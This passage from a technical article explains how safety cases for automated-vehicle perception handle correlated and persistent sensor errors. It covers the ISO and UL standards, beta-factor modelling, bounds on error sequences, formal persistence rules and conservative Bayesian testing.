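Public records don't show how often a car's channels miss the same object. Even a company with all the sensor data can't easily prove that shared misses are rare, because proving a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the system is acceptably safe, therefore has to allow for shared and lasting errors without relying on proof that they are rare.

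### What the standards require

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well people can control it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, which sets how rigorous the development must be. Developing to level D is expensive, so the standard permits decomposition, in which two redundant elements share a strict requirement and each gets a lower level. For example, a level D requirement can become two level B requirements.

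*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives two conditions for decomposition. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be "sufficiently independent". To show that the second condition is met, engineers carry out a dependent-failure analysis, in which they look for causes that could make both elements fail. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers decomposition and this analysis.

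The method suits hardware. A chip fails because of wear or a manufacturing flaw, so engineers can protect a spare with a separate power supply and cooling. Most perception errors come from the scene or the training data rather than a broken part, so two channels with separate computers and suppliers can still both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing. Part 9 also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system works when it has no fault.

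*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) adapts the hardware approach by treating a network's unwanted output as a component failure. It calls for at least three redundant networks with different models, training data and development teams. This probably helps, but in experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, networks trained on separate images still had error correlations of about 0.6.

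ISO 21448 fits perception better because it covers hazards that arise without a fault. Developers must look for triggering conditions, which are specific conditions in a scenario, such as low sun, that set off a hazardous reaction. They must then evaluate how the system responds and show that the remaining risk is acceptable for the whole vehicle. But *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) points out that the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment.

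Two newer ISO documents extend this work. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers training data, quantitative targets and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument once cars are in use. According to Patel and Jung, developers must report when a system meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs. ISO/PAS 8800 also treats nearly identical frames in the training and test data as a lack of independence. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems, including monitoring and software changes after release.

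UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and design teams are expected to add to its lists of topics. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for Levels 3 to 5 and that UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 fill the gap.

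| Document | Main subject | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from limited performance | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First, December 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Complete automated driving systems | First, April 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third, March 2023 |

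Several of these documents will change. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, on software, has a draft third edition, and the comment period for a working draft of the new Part 9 closed in March 2026. The Part 9 draft still covers decomposition and dependent failures, and still excludes nominal performance. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 for revision.

### Reserving a share of failures for common causes

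The simplest replacement for independence comes from hardware reliability. Engineers assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures, β, has a cause that also makes the other channel fail. If each channel fails with probability p per hour, then

P(both) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

The first term is the reserved share, and the second is the chance that both channels fail separately in the same hour. The claimed chance of a joint failure therefore cannot be lower than βp.

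Suppose p is 10⁻⁴ and β is 0.05. The product rule gives 10⁻⁸, but the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 500 times as much. With this β, a second channel can make failure at most 20 times rarer, however good both channels are.

This limits which targets a company can support by testing its channels separately. For a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, each channel may fail at most once in 50,000 hours, which takes about 150,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence. A large fleet can drive that many hours. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, each channel would need about 150 million hours, more than 20 times as many as Waymo's whole fleet has driven.

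The value of β is hard to justify. When p is small, β is almost the same as the correlation ρ, so measuring a very low β is just as impractical as measuring a very low ρ. β would have to be about 0.025 for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. For the camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues tested, it would have to be about 0.19, even within 10 m. Those detectors made far more errors than a safety-critical channel could be allowed to make, but a β of 0.05 may still be optimistic for two perception channels.

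If the company chooses a high β, it loses most of the credit for its second channel. The method also assumes that β does not rise as the channels improve, but it would rise if engineers removed only the errors that the channels don't share. A β chosen from clear-weather driving may be much too low in fog.

### Setting requirements on sequences of errors

The β-factor accounts for errors shared between channels but not for how long they last. A safety case can address duration by setting requirements on whole sequences of errors. *The missing link* offers a template for this and applies it to a lidar detector in the stopped-car situation that Salvi and colleagues later used.

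The argument starts with a hazardous misperception pattern. This has two parts, a driving scenario in which some behaviour would cause a crash, and the sequences of perception errors that would cause that behaviour. Here the scenario is a stopped car ahead, and the behaviour is an interruption in braking. The template then bounds the crash probability by a product:

exposure to the scenario × chance of the error sequence in that scenario × chance of a crash if both occur

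Physical analysis and simulation showed that an interruption of 0.48 s, or five frames, could be enough for a crash. Losing the track takes nine misses, and adding these five gives the 14 in the earlier example. The pattern therefore includes every approach, of up to 55 frames, with 14 or more misses, consecutive or not. This is cautious because scattered misses might do no harm, and the case study also assumes that every such sequence ends in a crash.

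The next step divides the scenario by conditions that affect perception but not the car's motion. The case study uses only two, crowded scenes and all others. A linking expression then connects the miss rate in single frames to the chance of the whole sequence. If p is the chance of a miss in one frame and misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

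where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55.

| Scenes | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with error margin | Bound on 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

Crowded scenes are about 4% of the total but account for nearly 90% of the combined bound, because the test included only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide error margin. The detector did no worse in these scenes than in others. Collecting more crowded frames might therefore reduce the bound with less effort than improving the detector.

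The combined chance of a dangerous sequence is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Multiplying this by the exposure gives a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second, or at most about one crash every 125 hours.

Correlation over time affects the safety case through the linking expression. *The missing link* acknowledges that assuming independence is unsuitable for unusual cars, because a detector that misses one in the first frame will probably keep missing it. Suppose 1% of stopped cars are of a kind that the detector misses in every frame. With 80 stopped cars an hour, as in the case study, these misses alone could cause 0.8 crashes an hour, although they add only about one percentage point to the miss rate per frame.

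A linking expression can also work without any assumption about correlation. With a miss rate of 6.7%, an approach of 55 frames contains 3.7 misses on average. At most 26% of approaches (3.7 ÷ 14) can therefore contain 14 or more misses, however the misses are arranged. For ordinary scenes, this bound is about 23,000 times higher than the one that assumes independence. Applied to both kinds of scene, it would allow about 22 crashes an hour.

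Calculating a useful bound between these extremes requires recordings long enough to show how misses follow one another, for example to fit the two-state model described earlier. Each condition can have its own expression, so unusual cars and ordinary cars can have different ones. This approach requires a separate analysis for every hazard, and engineers must repeat much of it if they change the tracker or the braking policy. Retraining the detector takes less rework, because mostly the frame-level measurements need repeating.

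The result also depends on having listed all the hazards. *The missing link* suggests starting from an American list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in situations that people handle easily.

### Persistence rules that software can check

A simpler way to limit lasting errors is to write a rule against them and search recordings for violations. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a formal language for this purpose. Engineers can use it to write rules about objects, their positions and the order of events, and software can check recorded perception data against each rule.

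One of their rules requires the system to assign a new object a class within one second and then keep that class until the object disappears. If t₀ is the time of the first detection and t₁ the time when the object gets its class, the rule requires

t₁ ≤ t₀ + 1 s, and class(t) = class(t₁) at every later time t while the object is in view

In a short sequence from the KITTI driving dataset, a detector broke this rule in the third frame by relabeling a cyclist as a pedestrian. Uber's system in Tempe would have broken it 0.4 s after first detecting the pedestrian, when the label changed from vehicle to other. If the rule is too strict, engineers can instead require the right class in at least four of every five frames.

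A similar rule could cover misses. In the earlier pedestrian example, it would forbid any gap in detection longer than 1.1 s while a pedestrian is in the car's lane and 40 m away. This rule does not assume that frames are independent, because it limits the length of the gap directly.

Checking for gaps requires recordings in which every pedestrian is labelled. Other rules need no labels, such as that an object may not jump across the scene between frames, or that every three-dimensional box must contain at least one lidar point. These rules are practical to check on large amounts of fleet data, but they do not catch a pedestrian whom the system never detects or consistently labels as a post.

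The checks run after the drive. Testing arbitrary rules with many objects and time limits can take impractically long, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identified a restricted set of rules that software can check efficiently. The results also depend on how the tracker identifies objects. If it gives a pedestrian a new identity after a gap, the class rule starts again and can miss a change in class. A recording with no violations shows only that the system obeyed the rule on those roads, so engineers still need enough independent recordings to estimate how often it breaks the rule in general.

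### Separate targets for each triggering condition

Patel and Jung calculated how many such recordings a test needs. Their detector consists of four separately trained networks that process lidar data. The system can discard a detection if the networks disagree about the object's position or are not confident that it exists. The target was for no more than 1% of the accepted detections in a frame, on average, to be wrong, counting both ghosts and badly placed boxes.

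They set a threshold for discarding detections using recordings from one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged in another, such as rain. A statistical test then had three possible results: the system met the target, failed it, or the data could not settle the question. If α is the largest acceptable share of errors and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion, the smallest number of independent recordings that can show success is

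n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

and only if none of them contains an error. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 recordings. Testing it takes another 368, because the 5% also has to cover the risk of wrongly finding that the system failed.

Frames from the same recording, meaning one separate stretch of driving, are not independent because they show the same road, weather and cars. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. Patel and Jung got a definite answer in 168 of their 240 comparisons when they counted each frame as independent, but in only five when they counted recordings. None of those five was at the 1% target.

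The 667 recordings, at 20 s each, would total less than four hours of driving. The effort goes into finding 667 separate occasions, labelling the recordings and repeating both steps for each condition. Even the nuScenes recordings are not fully independent, because some come from the same longer drive.

When a transferred threshold met the 1% limit in the frame-based results, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A company could therefore meet a target for ghost detections by discarding most correct detections, so it also needs a target for missed cars.

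Overall scores can hide a problem in a new condition. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty separated correct from wrong detections rose from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain. But with a threshold chosen for a looser 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections also rose, from 9% to 17%. The rainy recordings were few and came from different places and traffic, so these figures don't show that rain caused the increase.

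The same formula works for joint misses. If engineers run two channels together in rain and want to show that both miss a pedestrian in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent encounters without a joint miss. The test makes no assumption about how the channels' errors are related. But stricter targets require more encounters, about three million for a target of one in a million.

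If the system meets the same limit in each kind of weather, it meets that limit for any mixture of them, so the company doesn't have to predict how often it will rain. This still assumes that the rain in the recordings resembles the rain on the road, and that someone has identified the conditions that matter. Salvi and colleagues partly automate the search for these conditions. Their software groups recordings by features such as weather, time of day and image contrast, and learns readable rules about where the detector is unreliable. The car can also use these rules to generate warnings while driving. But the software can't find a condition that none of the recorded features describes.

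### Combining driving records with cautious prior beliefs

Testing the whole vehicle avoids the problem of dependence between channels, because an accident counts whether one channel failed or all of them did. But this testing requires many miles of driving. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, try to reduce the number of miles by also using evidence from before road testing, such as simulation and verification of the safety subsystems.

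In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible accident rate, and updates it with the driving record. When accidents are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of it. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a few statements, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal". Of all the priors that fit these statements, it uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

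Let θ be the prior confidence that the fatal accident rate per mile is no higher than the goal ε. After n miles without a fatal accident, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a less strict limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁸, the earlier figure of one fatal accident per 100 million miles for human drivers. The engineering goal is 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times safer. The formula gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

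| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Miles without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 10% | 520 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 75 million |

The usual method uses no prior and requires the 300 million miles calculated earlier, although its 95% confidence level is not the probability that the car meets the limit. Strong prior evidence cuts that distance by three quarters, but with weak prior evidence this method requires more miles than the usual one.

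With a prior confidence of 90%, one fatal accident raises the requirement from 75 million miles to about 1.7 billion, compared with 470 million for the usual method. This calculation uses a lowest believable accident rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as an example. The method needs such a limit because even perfect software can't prevent every tyre failure. The requirement rises so much because, under the least favourable prior, the 90% is now confidence that the car is nearly perfect, and an accident is strong evidence against that.

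So the prior needs strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues propose basing it on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, later proved to be free of dangerous faults. Few driverless systems have a record long enough for this. If a company instead gets its 90% by multiplying the miss rates of its camera and lidar channels, the calculation again assumes that the channels fail independently.

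The formula also assumes that the accident rate is constant and that accidents in different miles are independent. Waymo's construction-zone incidents came in clusters, which makes independence doubtful for errors that a whole fleet shares. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the test miles must come from the same version of the software. At two million miles a week, 75 million miles would take about nine months, but Waymo has replaced releases much sooner. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to carry evidence from one version to the next, but the assessor must then justify a belief about how the change affected safety.

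Assessors can apply the same approach to a single component, such as a monitor that accepts or rejects planned paths. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use an invented log of 50,000 decisions in one set of driving conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. They found that even methods that seem cautious can make the software look safer than the evidence justifies when the records are incomplete in this way.

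A more detailed log takes more work to produce because someone has to decide whether each decision was right. This is hardest when the monitor intervenes. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, so the count of failures depends partly on a model of human behaviour.
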